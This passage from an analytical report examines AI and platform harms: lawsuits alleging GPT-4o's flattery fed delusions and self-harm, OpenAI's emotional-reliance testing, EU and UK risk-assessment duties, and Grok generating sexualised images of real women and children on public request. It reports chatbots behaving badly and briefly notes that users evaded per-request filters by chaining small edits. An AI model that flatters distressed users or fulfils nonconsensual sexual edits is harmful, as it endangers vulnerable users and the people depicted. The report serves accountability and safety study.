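More lawsuits followed in 2026, and their claims remain allegations. CBS News' *She confided in ChatGPT the night of her suicide* reported on a mother who says the chatbot's design led to her daughter's death. In July a Californian with bipolar disorder alleged that ChatGPT had deepened his delusions and encouraged him to attempt suicide, according to Law360's *Calif. Man Says ChatGPT Fueled Bipolar Delusion, Self-Harm*. In October Tech Justice Law, which represents people suing technology companies, announced three more suits,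 one of them over the death of a 15-year-old. Law360's *ChatGPT Murder Plot* describes a suit alleging that ChatGPT fed a North Carolina woman's delusions about her husband and then helped her plan his murder. The suit also claims that OpenAI puts engagement before safety.

Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT* describes a suit that is not about flattery. The parents of a woman with epilepsy allege that ChatGPT designed a schedule for reducing the medication that was keeping her alive. She died in 2026, long after OpenAI had withdrawn HH.

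### How many users are at risk?

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) gave the first estimates of how common sensitive conversations are. In a given week, about 0.07% of users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, 0.15% had conversations that explicitly indicated possible suicidal planning or intent, and 0.15% seemed unusually attached to ChatGPT. With 800 million weekly users, that is about 560,000 people in the first group and 1.2 million in each of the others, with some overlap.

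These numbers describe how many people in distress use ChatGPT, not how many it has harmed. Many would have been ill without it. The estimates also date from after August 2025, when GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o as the default, so they can't show how many people were affected in the spring. OpenAI warns that the estimates depend heavily on how it measures such rare conversations. Mental health professionals told the Times that the company may be understating the risk, because people prone to delusional thinking could make up 5% to 15% of the population.

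GPT-5 seems safer than GPT-4o. Clinicians working with OpenAI compared the two models on difficult conversations and found that the October 2025 version of GPT-5 gave 39% fewer undesirable answers about severe mental health symptoms, 52% fewer about self-harm and 42% fewer about emotional reliance. The clinicians agreed with one another 71% to 77% of the time, so the exact percentages are uncertain.

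OpenAI's automated scores improved much more. Its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* reports an emotional reliance score of 0.507 for the August version of GPT-5 and 0.976 for the October version. This probably overstates the improvement, because OpenAI had deliberately built the tests from cases that its existing models handled badly. Still, the low August score shows that three months after promising to take such behaviour more seriously, OpenAI had released a model that often failed on difficult conversations about emotional reliance. It had also not yet made emotional reliance part of its standard safety tests.

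### Why GPT-4o was hard to retire

OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT when it launched GPT-5 in August 2025. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* described the new model as less sycophantic and better at avoiding unhealthy emotional reliance. But some paying users wanted GPT-4o back because they preferred its warmth and conversational style, and OpenAI restored it for them. In October the head of ChatGPT told staff that the safer model was not connecting with users, and an accompanying memo set a goal of increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year.

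OpenAI (2026) announced in January that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February. Only 0.1% of users still chose the model each day, though that is probably hundreds of thousands of people. The retirement went ahead, but OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models* confirms that the model remained available to outside developers. *OpenAI removes access to sycophancy-prone GPT-4o model* (Silberling, 2026) reports that it still scored higher for sycophancy than any other OpenAI model.

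OpenAI undid the April update in about 24 hours. Removing GPT-4o took six months from the first attempt, because people had grown attached to it. This is a version of Collingridge's dilemma in which the harm itself, emotional attachment, makes the technology harder to change.

### What changed in the review

In May 2025 OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its deployment review. It also said it would treat problems with a model's behaviour, such as deception or an unsuitable personality, as reasons to block a launch. It would do so based on indirect measurements or testers' impressions, "even when metrics like A/B testing look good". It planned to let volunteers try some models before release and to announce even minor updates with their known limitations. In October it added emotional reliance and mental health emergencies other than suicide to its standard safety tests for future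 models.

OpenAI's reports from 2026 show that it now tests emotional reliance regularly. The *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), published in July, includes long simulated conversations in which an artificial user tries to draw the model into unsafe replies about mental health, emotional reliance or self-harm. The conversation changes with the model's replies, so the test can reveal problems that appear only after many messages. GPT-5.6 Sol, the most capable model in the series, kept to OpenAI's rules in 95.3% of its replies in the emotional reliance test. OpenAI gives no minimum score that a model must reach.

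Neither this card nor an August update to it has a heading for sycophancy. OpenAI may test for sycophancy without reporting the results separately, but outsiders cannot check whether the promised test exists or how models perform on it.

OpenAI's newer method of replaying old conversations with an unreleased model would probably have caught the flattery in HH, but only if someone had told the graders to look for it. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the company also searched the replayed conversations for kinds of misbehaviour it had not seen before, and found none. This search is useful because it doesn't depend entirely on someone anticipating the problem.

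OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) includes a rule that the model should not encourage users of any age to form exclusive or dependent relationships with it. The card reports better scores on emotional reliance for users under 18. OpenAI also introduced alignment tests that can block even internal use of a model, but largely because of Astra's hacking abilities.

The August update to GPT-5.6 is the clearest test of the promise to block launches. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026) reports that the new version of Sol did significantly worse than the previous ChatGPT model in simulated conversations about self-harm. The share of replies that broke OpenAI's rules tripled, from 3.3% to 9.9%. But a trial with real users had shown no increase in undesirable replies about self-harm, mental health or emotional reliance, and OpenAI released the model.

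This is close to the situation that the 2025 promise described, since an indirect measurement looked bad and a trial with users looked good. Unlike in April 2025, OpenAI counted undesirable replies in the trial instead of relying on what users liked, and it published the bad result on the day of the launch. The test is also deliberately difficult, and Sol still scored better on it than the May 2026 version of ChatGPT's default model. The decision to launch may well have been correct.

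Whether the trial justified it depends on the trial's size, which OpenAI did not report. In 2025 the company estimated that about 0.05% of messages contained signs of suicidal thoughts or intent. A trial with 100,000 messages would include about 50 of these. If the share that received bad replies rose from 1% to 3%, the expected number of bad replies would rise only from 0.5 to 1.5, which nobody could distinguish from chance. With 10 million messages, it would rise from 50 to 150, and the increase would be obvious. OpenAI said it would keep monitoring the model after release and investigate why the two results disagreed.

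## TikTok Lite and the legal duty to assess a feature before launch

OpenAI decided for itself which checks the April update to GPT-4o needed. Large social media companies have less freedom in the European Union and the United Kingdom, where the law requires them to assess some new features before launch. The first case the European Commission closed under the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) concerned such a feature, a rewards programme in the TikTok Lite app.

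### Points for watching videos

TikTok Lite is a smaller version of TikTok that takes up less memory and works on slower connections. In France and Spain, it gave users points for watching and liking videos, following creators, inviting friends and logging in every day. Users could exchange the points for gift cards from companies such as Amazon, or for virtual coins to tip creators. The rewards were for adults, but the European Commission was already investigating whether TikTok's age checks worked. The Commission dates the launch to April 2024, while South China Morning Post's *EU launches probe, threatens to suspend TikTok Lite app’s ‘addictive’ rewards* says the app arrived in March.

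On 17 April the Commission gave TikTok one day to hand over its risk assessment, and TikTok missed the deadline, according to EUbusiness. On 22 April the Commission opened formal proceedings and threatened to suspend the programme. Table.Media's *DSA* (2024) reported that TikTok submitted an assessment on 23 April. TikTok suspended the programme itself on 24 April.

The European Commission's *TikTok commits to permanently withdraw TikTok Lite Rewards programme from the EU* (2024) reports that TikTok promised to withdraw the programme from the EU for good and not to launch another that would get around the withdrawal. On 5 August, 105 days after opening the case, the Commission made both commitments binding, so that breaking either would breach the DSA and could lead to a fine. TikTok did not admit to breaking the law, and the Commission closed the case without ruling on whether it had.

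### Who decides that a risk is critical?

Article 34 of the DSA applies to platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Every year they must assess their "systemic risks", which include the spread of illegal content, threats to elections and fundamental rights, and serious harm to people's physical or mental well-being. They must also assess these risks before deploying any function "likely to have a critical impact" on them.

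This rule is partly circular, because a company has to form a view of the risk to find out whether it must assess the risk. According to the European Commission's *Streszczenie decyzji Komisji z dnia 5 sierpnia 2024 r* (2024), the Polish text of its official summary of the decision, TikTok concluded after a preliminary analysis that the rewards should not have a critical impact, and therefore that it did not have to do a full assessment. The Commission disagreed because TikTok was combining several ways of keeping people in the app, which it thought likely to have a critical effect on compulsive use.

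TikTok says it wrote its analysis down before the launch. In *Document related to the COMMISSION DECISION of 5.8.2024 Tik Tok*, Mateescu (2025) asked the Commission for a copy, quoting a passage from the full decision that dates the analysis to 31 March 2024 and gives its title as "Critical Impact Risk Assessment". The analysis does not seem to be public. If it discussed compulsive use but rated the danger low, TikTok failed on the second of the four questions, whether the people deciding gave the harm weight. If it never mentioned compulsive use, TikTok failed on the first.

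Hindsight bias can't have affected the Commission's judgment much. Its officials acted within weeks of the launch, before anyone had shown that the rewards had harmed users, so they judged the design on much the same information that TikTok had. But because they acted so early, nobody will find out whether the programme would have made people addicted, or whether the Commission's warning was correct.

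The Commission also decided that extra safeguards could not solve the problem, because the points directly rewarded people for using the app regularly and for longer. TikTok's time limits barely reduced teenagers' use, which gives some support to that view. According to the summary, any function that directly rewards regular or prolonged use may have a critical impact, so TikTok must inform the Commission before launching one in the EU.

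That makes the threshold clearer for rewards but helps less with features whose dangers are harder to see, such as the retweet button.

### Snapchat's risk ratings

The UK's Online Safety Act of 2023 covers services of any size on which users can see what other users post. Providers must carry out a "suitable and sufficient" assessment of the risk of illegal content and, if children are likely to use the service, of the risk of harm to them. They must also assess the effects of any significant change to the service's design or operation before making it.

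The British wording avoids some of the circularity, since a company can often tell that a change is significant before it knows whether the change is dangerous. But a change that seems minor can still be dangerous. OpenAI expected its April update to be "fairly subtle", and a social media company that honestly thought the same of a change would see no need for a new assessment.

Ofcom, the communications regulator, enforces the Act. In January, Ofcom (2026) reported that it had reviewed 104 risk assessments during 2025, totalling more than 10,000 pages. It told 11 platforms that it had serious concerns, and all of them sent revised versions or more information. Only Snapchat, a messaging app, needed a further formal process.

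Ofcom objected that Snapchat had underestimated how likely illegal content was to appear on its service. Companies have a reason to underestimate risks, because a service that rates its risks higher must adopt more of the safety measures in Ofcom's codes of practice. Snapchat's first revision did not satisfy Ofcom, which then said it was considering enforcement action. Snapchat agreed to reassess every rating, and Ofcom reported "material changes to its risk ratings across the board".

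Ofcom's pressure therefore changed how much weight Snapchat gave to harms it had presumably already listed. It is less clear whether users became safer, because Ofcom did not publish the old and new ratings and said it would next examine whether Snapchat's safety measures worked. Snapchat was also reassessing a service that had been running for more than a decade, so it had years of complaints to consult, which a company assessing an unreleased feature does not have.

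### Instagram Instants

On 6 October 2026, Ofcom opened an investigation into whether Meta adequately assessed the risks of a new feature, Instagram Instants, before launching it in May 2026. *Investigation into Meta’s compliance with illegal content risk assessment duties* (Ofcom, 2026) covers both illegal content and harm to children. This is the regulator's first investigation of Meta under the Online Safety Act, according to *Ofcom opens first investigation into Meta under Online Safety Act* (Fox, 2026).

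Instagram's Instants feature lets people send photos that recipients can open only once. It sends each photo as soon as the user takes it, and offers an undo button. Many users did not realise that photos were sent immediately and shared pictures they had taken only to try the feature, according to The News International's *UK regulator probes Meta over child safety risks in Instagram's 'Instants' feature* (2026). Meta could have discovered that problem by watching a few dozen people use Instants for the first time. Such a test is much less likely to include an adult who uses disappearing photos to approach children, so Meta would have had to look for that risk deliberately.

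Meta had plenty of experience to draw on because Snapchat has offered disappearing photos since 2011. Free Press Journal's *Meta's Instagram Instant Feature Under Investigation For Risk Checks* reports that Meta replied that Instants blocks screenshots, resharing and forwarding, and that it carried out a risk analysis and briefed Ofcom several times before launch. Blocking screenshots will stop some people from keeping a child's picture, but not someone who photographs the screen with a second phone.

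If Meta's account is right, the dispute is about the quality of its analysis, and Ofcom could have voiced its concerns at those briefings. Whether it did is not public. The Act does not require a company to get Ofcom's approval before a launch, and the investigation began about five months after this launch.

Ofcom does not appear to have announced any findings yet. If it decides that Meta broke the law, it can fine the company up to £18 million or 10% of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company and its compliance with duties* (2026) also covers risk assessments. Ofcom opened it in January after an outcry over the Grok chatbot, and it was still open in mid-October.

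### "Reasonably foreseeable misuse" in the AI Act

The EU's AI Act defines "reasonably foreseeable misuse" as using an AI system in a way that does not fit its intended purpose but may result from reasonably foreseeable human behaviour or interaction with other systems. The idea comes from product safety law. EU machinery rules from 2006 already required manufacturers to consider "readily predictable human behaviour", which would include a worker reaching past a guard to clear a jam.

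The definition explains foreseeable misuse in terms of foreseeable behaviour, so it does not settle how likely the behaviour must be or who should be able to predict it. Stalking with a product like the AirTag would be an easy case. The fake dating agency that used ChatGPT for translation and accounts would be harder, because translating messages is one of ChatGPT's intended uses. A lawyer could argue that the scammers misused the translations rather than the system.

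Article 9 of the EU's AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk AI system, such as one that screens job applicants, to evaluate the risks of both intended use and reasonably foreseeable misuse. The provider must then reduce those risks, and repeat the process throughout the system's life. An amendment postponed these duties from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring, and from August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

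Most general chatbots and image generators are not high-risk systems under the Act. Since August 2025, developers of the most capable general-purpose models have had a separate duty to assess systemic risks, which include reasonably foreseeable negative effects on public health and safety. This duty concerns large-scale harm from the model, so a company could comply with it and still give little thought to how a stalker might use a new feature.

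### Snapchat's speed filter

Someone has usually been hurt by the time an American court decides what a company should have foreseen. Two lawsuits concerned a Snapchat filter that showed the phone's speed on a photo or video. In September 2015 Christal McGee allegedly accelerated past 100 miles per hour in Georgia while using Snapchat and hit Wentworth Maynard's car, leaving Maynard with severe brain damage. In May 2017 three young men died in Wisconsin when their car left the road at about 113 miles per hour, shortly after one of them had opened the filter. Their parents alleged that many users believed Snapchat would reward them for recording a speed above 100 miles per hour.

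Snap, which owns Snapchat, won both cases at first. In the Wisconsin case, *Lemmon v. Snap*, a federal judge relied on Section 230, a law that protects online services from liability for what their users publish. The Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit reversed that ruling in May 2021 because the parents were suing over Snap's own design, not a user's post. The court did not decide whether Snap had been negligent.

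The Georgia case, *Maynard v. Snapchat*, dealt with foreseeability more directly. A lower court had held that a manufacturer has no duty to design against a customer's intentional misuse that injures someone else. In March 2022 the Supreme Court of Georgia rejected that as a general rule and held that a manufacturer must take reasonable care to choose designs that reduce "reasonably foreseeable risks of harm", which can include a customer's misuse.

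The Maynards alleged that Snap knew drivers were using the filter at over 100 miles per hour as a game, knew of at least one earlier crash, and had warned users not to use the app while driving. The court ruled that these allegations were enough for the case to continue, though Snap could still dispute them. The warning helped the Maynards because it suggested that Snap had thought of the danger.

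Snap had described the harm but did not give it enough weight to remove the filter. It added warnings and later stopped the filter from showing speeds above 35 miles per hour. In June 2021, about six weeks after the Ninth Circuit's ruling, NPR reported that Snap was removing the filter. Snap said hardly anyone used it. If so, Snap could have removed it earlier with little effect on its users.

| Rule | Who must comply | What they must consider | When outsiders usually judge it |
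|---|---|---|---|
| Digital Services Act, Article 34 | Very large platforms and search engines | Systemic risks, yearly and before functions likely to have a critical impact | After launch, possibly before any known injury |
| Online Safety Act | Services of any size that carry users' posts | Illegal content and harm to children, including before significant changes | After launch, possibly before any known injury |
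| AI Act, Article 9 | Providers of high-risk AI systems | Intended use and reasonably foreseeable misuse | Not yet in application |
| Georgia product liability law | Manufacturers | Reasonably foreseeable risks of a design | After an injury |

The timing in the last column matters because a court judging Snap already knows about the crash, just as the trial group in Kamin and Rachlinski's drawbridge experiment knew about the flood. A regulator reading an assessment before any injury can't be biased by the outcome, but it can worry too much about a harm that would never have happened.

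### Do the duties produce foresight or paperwork?

Critics say companies treat the assessments as a formality. The Molly Rose Foundation (2025), a British suicide prevention charity, wrote to Ofcom asking it to investigate Meta's assessments. The charity argued that a proper assessment should have captured risks that Meta was by then "rushing to close", and complained of a culture that treats safety as "a largely reactive and tick-box undertaking". The charity campaigns for stricter rules, and its letter shows only what it thought of one company.

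A more limited criticism of the EU's assessments is that regulators had not prescribed a method for them. *When Transparency Falls Short* (2026) found this using the risk reports of eight platforms. Facebook and Instagram, both owned by Meta, reported risks in the same way, but every other platform had its own approach. *Click, Branch, Audit* (2026) also describes methods for assessing systemic risks as missing.

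When platforms assess risk without a common method, readers struggle to tell a careful report from a careless one. Suppose one platform rates the risk of compulsive use as "medium" and another rates it as 3 out of 5. Readers can't tell which platform expects more harm, or check either rating against later events, unless the platforms state how many users they expect to be affected and how badly.

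Under the DSA, independent auditors provide a second check on platforms, which must correct any deficiencies the auditors find and document how they did so (*Doing Audits Right?*, 2025). But it is much easier for an auditor to verify that a company held its meetings and filled in its forms than to verify that it thought of the right harms. An auditor who reads the same internal documents as the company may also miss the same harms.

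The enforcement cases are the best evidence in favor of the duty to assess. The Commission got TikTok to suspend the rewards two days after opening proceedings, whereas the courts have spent four years on the AirTag without deciding whether its safeguards were adequate. Ofcom made Snapchat redo its ratings. Even a poor assessment can help a regulator because it records what the company said it expected. In its separate case on TikTok's addictive design, the Commission drew on the company's risk reports and internal data, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. The law firm Crowell & Moring reported that the Commission preliminarily found TikTok had disregarded indicators of harm in its assessment.

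All of these successes required officials to read an assessment and object to it. The duty alone did not stop TikTok from launching the rewards or lead Snapchat to rate its risks properly the first time. It may have led other companies to drop or change features before launch, but outsiders would never hear about those cases, so the public ones could make the duty look less effective than it is.

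The duty can also discourage candour. An engineer who writes that a feature will probably help people stalk their former partners is using the assessment well, but victims' lawyers could quote the document, as they quoted Apple's. A cautious company might prefer to write that "some users may misuse location data", which is too vague to be useful in court or in design. Regulators can counter this by treating a missing or understated risk more severely than an admitted one. Ofcom did roughly that with Snapchat, which faced enforcement for rating its risks too low and avoided it by raising its ratings.

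Researchers could test the quality of these assessments more directly by comparing the harms predicted in each report with those that followed. The reports in *When Transparency Falls Short* came out between August 2024 and January 2025, so about two years of later events are available for comparison. Nobody seems to have published such a study. It would have to allow for redactions and for harms the platforms prevented, but the predictions are dated and the companies can no longer change them.

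## Grok's image editing and the warnings before it

From late December 2025, users of X (formerly Twitter) could ask its chatbot Grok to alter photographs that other people had posted there. X and Grok both belonged to xAI, an AI company founded by Elon Musk and since renamed SpaceX Super Intelligence (SpaceXSI). Many users had Grok undress women and, in some cases, children. The outcry led to Ofcom's investigation of X and to a European case about whether X had assessed the feature's risks before launch.

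### One public reply

A nudification app turns a photo of a clothed person into a fake nude. *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit* (Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou, 2026) explains that to humiliate someone this way, an abuser used to have to find a suitable tool, get a photo, make the fake in private and then publish it somewhere else. On X, one short reply was enough, because the photo was already in the thread and Grok posted the altered version below it, where the victim and her followers could see it.

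Bouchaud (2026) collected 50,000 posts that mentioned Grok between 25 December and 1 January for *Grok Unleashed*, a report by the research group AI Forensics. At least a quarter asked for an image. About 95% of the 50,000 posts were replies, and 97.5% of those replies came from someone who had not written the original post. In some threads, teenagers had asked Grok for innocent edits of their own photos, such as being shown as a ballerina. Strangers then replied with sexual requests, and Grok carried them out.

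This design also gave X information that a separate app lacks. X knows who posted a photo and which user wants to alter it, so it could have required the poster's permission. A determined abuser could have saved the photo and uploaded it again, but would then have had to take one of the steps Grok had removed.

### Warnings before December 2025

People had been making fake nudes of real women for years. *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* (2026) maps the technologies involved, drawing on earlier studies of nudification apps, deepfake forums and the sites that distribute the pictures. The forum Mr. Deepfakes hosted 43,000 sexual videos depicting 3,800 people at its peak in 2023. Newspapers had covered this misuse by 2025, so anyone adding photo editing to a social network that year could have known about it.

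They could also have learned about it from X. In June 2025, a post complaining about Grok's edits of photos of real women got more than 27 million views, according to *Elon Musk's xAI mission tried to boost users*, a Washington Post investigation by Siddiqui, Tiku and Dwoskin. A worker on Grok's image generator told the Post that requests to "undress" someone had been common since that spring, and estimated that Grok complied about 90% of the time.

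In August 2025, xAI released Grok Imagine, an image and video generator with a "Spicy" setting that could produce nudity. Ten days later, 15 consumer, privacy and child-safety organisations asked American attorneys general and the Federal Trade Commission to investigate it. Their letter, the Consumer Federation of America's *Urgent request for investigation into xAI's "Grok Imagine"* (2025), reported that the Spicy setting was not available for real photos that users uploaded. The groups wrote that removing this limit was a small choice that xAI could make at any moment, and that doing so "would unleash a torrent of obviously nonconsensual deepfakes".

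That prediction was specific enough to act on because it named both the harm and the safeguard preventing it. But it was not exact, because the groups were writing about a video setting and did not mention that Grok might post its edits publicly under the victim's own photo. They also addressed the letter to regulators, so people at xAI may not have read it.

In September, Business Insider published interviews with more than 30 current and former xAI workers. Some said users had asked Grok for sexual images of children and that it had sometimes produced them, according to Storyboard18's *Elon Musk's xAI under fire*. Workers also said the company had told them to flag such material in an internal system so it could be quarantined. If so, xAI had a procedure for handling this harm at least three months before it brought image editing to everyone on X.

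The Post published its account of internal warnings in February 2026, after the scandal. Two people told the paper that X's safety teams had repeatedly warned managers, in meetings and messages, that the AI tools could let users make illegal sexual images of children or celebrities. The Post obtained some documents, including a waiver asking staff to accept working with sexual content and the instructions for Grok's flirtatious AI companions, but it does not quote or date the warnings.

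| Warning or sign of trouble | Date | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Grok was undressing women in photos on X | June 2025 | A widely seen public post |
| Lifting the limit on real photos would cause a flood of deepfakes | 14 August 2025 | A dated letter from 15 organisations |
| Grok had produced sexual images of children | September 2025 | Workers' accounts, published before the launch |
| X's AI tools could produce illegal sexual images | Not given | Two unnamed people, speaking after the scandal |

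Hindsight could have influenced only the last row, and the case for foresight would be strong without it.

The claim that xAI's safety team had only two or three people for most of 2025 also comes from unnamed former employees. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) attributes this figure to internal documents, but the Post attributes it to two people. The Post also reports that X's safety staff struggled to find out which xAI team to contact with concerns, and that three senior employees responsible for safety and model behaviour announced in early December that they were leaving. If these accounts are right, few people at xAI were available to receive a warning from X.

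### How many images?

On 31 December, Musk shared a picture that Grok had made of him in a bikini. Over the next nine days Grok posted more than 4.4 million images, 14 times as many as in the previous nine days, as Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026) reported in the New York Times article *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*. Several groups have estimated how many of Grok's images were sexual:

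| Who counted | Period | Material examined | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bouchaud | 25 December to 1 January | 20,000 images | 53% showed people in minimal clothing |
| New York Times | 31 December to 8 January | 525,000 images, from 1 to 7 January | At least 41%, or 1.8 million, were sexualised images of women |
| Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH) | 29 December to 8 January | Random sample of 20,000 images | 65%, or about 3 million, were sexualised images of men, women or children |
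| Fontana and colleagues | 19 February to 27 March | 50,041 conversations with an image by Grok | About 3% contained a sexualised image of a real person that a user had requested |

The CCDH, a nonprofit that studies online abuse, counted a picture as sexualised if it showed someone in a sexual position, in revealing clothes such as swimwear, or covered in fluid meant to look sexual. This definition would include Musk's bikini picture. According to Particle.news' *Report Says Grok Flooded X With 3 Million Sexualized Images*, the group cautioned that it had not looked at the original photos or the requests, or determined whether anyone consented. The 3 million figure is therefore an estimate of sexualised images, and the number of victims could be much smaller. The Times got a lower figure partly because it counted only images of women and used a conservative method.

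The CCDH's most widely quoted number is its estimate of 23,000 sexualised images of children. The group found 101 in its sample and scaled this up to all of Grok's images. Chance alone could easily move a count of 101 by 20 in either direction, which would put the total between about 19,000 and 28,000. The true uncertainty is larger, because nobody can reliably tell a 17-year-old from a 19-year-old in a picture. Bouchaud checked a subset by hand and found 30 images of young women or girls in minimal clothing, and some of the children depicted looked younger than five.

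Another estimate is much lower than these but isn't directly comparable. The AI detection company Copyleaks found roughly one nonconsensual sexualised image a minute on 31 December, according to Indicator's *Grok brings nonconsensual image abuse to the masses*, whereas the CCDH's total works out at about 190 a minute. Copyleaks described only the stream of images it had observed, looked at the day the surge began, and tried to count only images made without consent.

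The study by Fontana and colleagues examined consent most carefully. A language model flagged 2,643 conversations in which a user seemed to have requested an intimate image of a real person and received one. A human annotator checked all of them and confirmed 1,526. Users presented themselves as the person in the picture in only 57 of the confirmed conversations. The annotator rejected 42% of the flagged conversations, which is a reason to be cautious about any count that relies mainly on software, although the model in this study had a harder task than detecting whether someone was wearing a bikini.

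### X's response in January

The first apparent apology came from Grok, after a user asked the chatbot to write one about an image of two young girls. Some people took it for a company statement. Ars Technica's *xAI silent after Grok sexualized images of kids; dril mocks Grok's "apology"* (2026) found no official acknowledgement from xAI, X or Musk by 2 January. But The Decoder's *Grok's image editing tool generated sexualized images of children* reported that xAI had admitted "lapses in safeguards" and was urgently fixing them. When Fortune (2026) asked for comment a week later, it got an automated reply that read "Legacy Media Lies".

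X put the responsibility on its users. A spokesperson said that anyone prompting Grok to make illegal content would "suffer the same consequences as if they upload illegal content", according to TechSpot. Musk said he was not aware of any "naked underage images" and blamed occasional unexpected results on "adversarial hacking". His denial does not cover the pictures of children in bikinis or transparent clothes that Bouchaud had documented. The requests in that report were also plain instructions that required no hacking.

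On 8 January X limited image creation in Grok's public replies to paying users. On 14 January it announced technical measures to stop Grok's account on X from editing images of real people to show them in bikinis or other revealing clothing. X also promised to block users from creating such images in places where they are illegal, and xAI promised the same for the separate Grok app.

X took eight days to restrict image editing at all and another six to address the misuse directly, whereas OpenAI took four days to start withdrawing its flattering GPT-4o update. X could have switched the feature off while its engineers worked, but it had a commercial reason to leave it on. X's head of product reported the highest engagement in the company's history in early January, without mentioning the images, and average daily downloads of the Grok app were 72% higher from 1 to 19 January than in the same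 part of December. These figures don't prove that X delayed for the sake of growth, but a pause could have reduced engagement and downloads.

### Did the restrictions work?

The restrictions reduced the number of images. Conger and colleagues report that it fell significantly after X limited Grok's images to paying users. At the end of December, at least a quarter of mentions asked Grok for an image. In February and March, only about 2.5% of the conversations that Fontana and colleagues collected included an image by Grok. The two shares aren't strictly comparable, because the December figure measures requests rather than finished images, but the gap is too wide for that difference to explain most of it.

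X was less successful at stopping the remaining users. After the second restriction, Grok largely ignored requests for bikinis on X but still put women in leotards and one-piece bathing suits. Its app and website kept producing sexual images in private. According to *Elon Musk's Grok still being used to generate explicit images* (Desmarais, 2026), a mid-January analysis found that an overwhelming majority of Grok's user-generated content showed nudity or sexual activity. We can't tell from this finding how many of the people shown were real.

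*Despite new curbs, Elon Musk's Grok at times produces sexualized images* (Reuters, 2026) describes the most direct test, in which nine reporters gave Grok a series of requests, often adding that the person in the photo had not consented. According to Malwarebytes, Grok produced sexualised images for 45 of 55 requests (82%) in the first round and 29 of 43 (67%) in a second round five days later. In 31 of the 45 cases, the reporters had told Grok that the person was vulnerable or would be humiliated. With so few requests, the fall from 82% to 67% could easily be due to chance, and a safeguard that lets two thirds of such requests through is poor even if the fall was real.

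Fontana and colleagues found abuse on every day of their study, which began a month after X announced the ban on revealing edits. Nine accounts were responsible for a fifth of the confirmed cases, about 34 each in only a sample of Grok's activity. X had promised to suspend people who made illegal images, and it should have been able to find nine accounts doing this in public. Another 1,436 conversations had images that were no longer available, perhaps because X or the users had deleted them, so the study may undercount the abuse.

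Part of the difficulty is technical, because many users asked for a sequence of small changes, each of which might look harmless on its own. A filter that checks one request at a time will miss the combined effect, so Fontana and colleagues recommend safeguards that check the whole conversation. But Reuters' reporters stated outright that the person did not consent, which a filter for single requests could have caught.

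In June, WIRED found dozens of sexual deepfakes of celebrities and an American politician on Grok's website, according to Clubic's *Malgré ses promesses, Grok continue d'héberger des deepfakes sexuels non consentis* (2026). In a stock market filing, SpaceX, which had bought xAI, estimated the legal risks connected with Grok at more than €460 million.

### What other developers refused

xAI would find it difficult to defend the feature by arguing that nobody knew how to make it safer. OpenAI's ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Meta's Llama declined the same kinds of request when Reuters tried them, according to TechStory. The consumer groups' letter quotes a journalist at The Verge who found in August 2025 that Google's Veo and OpenAI's Sora had safeguards against sexual content and celebrity deepfakes, while Grok Imagine produced topless videos of Taylor Swift on the first attempt, without being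 asked for nudity.

xAI's own products are further evidence. In August 2025 it did not offer the Spicy setting for uploaded photos, so it could evidently treat real photos differently from generated ones. And X announced its rule against revealing edits two weeks after the surge began, which suggests that at least a crude version did not need long research.

The comparison is limited because Reuters tested only blunt requests, which are easier to refuse than repeated attempts to get around a filter. Rival chatbots are also mostly used in private, so outsiders can't count their failures as they counted Grok's. Strict filters turn away some legitimate users too, such as a shop that wants to show its swimwear on a consenting model. David Evan Harris, who used to work on responsible AI at Meta, told the Post that other companies are now loosening their limits on realistic images of real people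 as they compete for users. Still, in early 2026 the major developers could refuse the requests that Grok was fulfilling in public.

### Regulators and lawsuits

On 26 January 2026 the European Commission opened a formal case against X under the Digital Services Act (*Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act*, 2026). One question is whether X sent the Commission a risk assessment of Grok's functions before deploying them, as the law requires for functions with a critical impact. The Commission wrote that the risks "seem to have materialised".

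The case was still undecided in early December. Vergnolle studied X's three yearly risk reports and found that none assessed Grok. One called child sexual abuse material a "highly adversarial area" but classed its spread as a "low risk item". Vergnolle argues that X had to include Grok because it is either part of X's service or a related system, though X may have thought that a chatbot fell outside the scope of a report on a social network. The Commission is asking whether X wrote a separate assessment before the December launch, which the yearly reports don't establish.

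On 14 October, Ofcom said it would narrow its investigation to X's duties concerning illegal content, including intimate image abuse and child sexual abuse material. It set aside the duties to protect children from legal but harmful content, without making a finding. Ofcom had discovered that some accounts with no proof of age could reach pornography on X in certain circumstances, which X fixed immediately. This fault was not directly related to the reports about Grok that had prompted the investigation. Ofcom aims to publish another update before the end of the year.

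In the newest cases, the attorneys general of Virginia and Oregon sued SpaceX, X and SpaceXSI on 23 November under consumer protection laws. Virginia alleges that the companies removed standard safeguards to attract users, and that Grok's published instructions included "assume good intent", according to AsiaOne's *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualised images* (2026). The state also claims that limiting image generation to paying users "simply made that generation profitable". SpaceXSI replied that explicit images of real people made without their consent have no place on X or in Grok, and that it adjusts its protections as abusers change their tactics. Both lawsuits rely heavily on press reports. If they reach the stage where the companies must hand over documents, the warnings the Post described may become public.

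xAI has been suing its users. It filed the first suit in July against a South Carolina man it accuses of generating child sexual abuse material, as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *xAI's first lawsuit against a user tests who is responsible*. Apple made a similar argument about stalkers in the AirTag case. A user who generates such material may well be guilty of a serious crime, but that doesn't settle whether the developer should have made it so easy.

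### The EU ban on nudification apps

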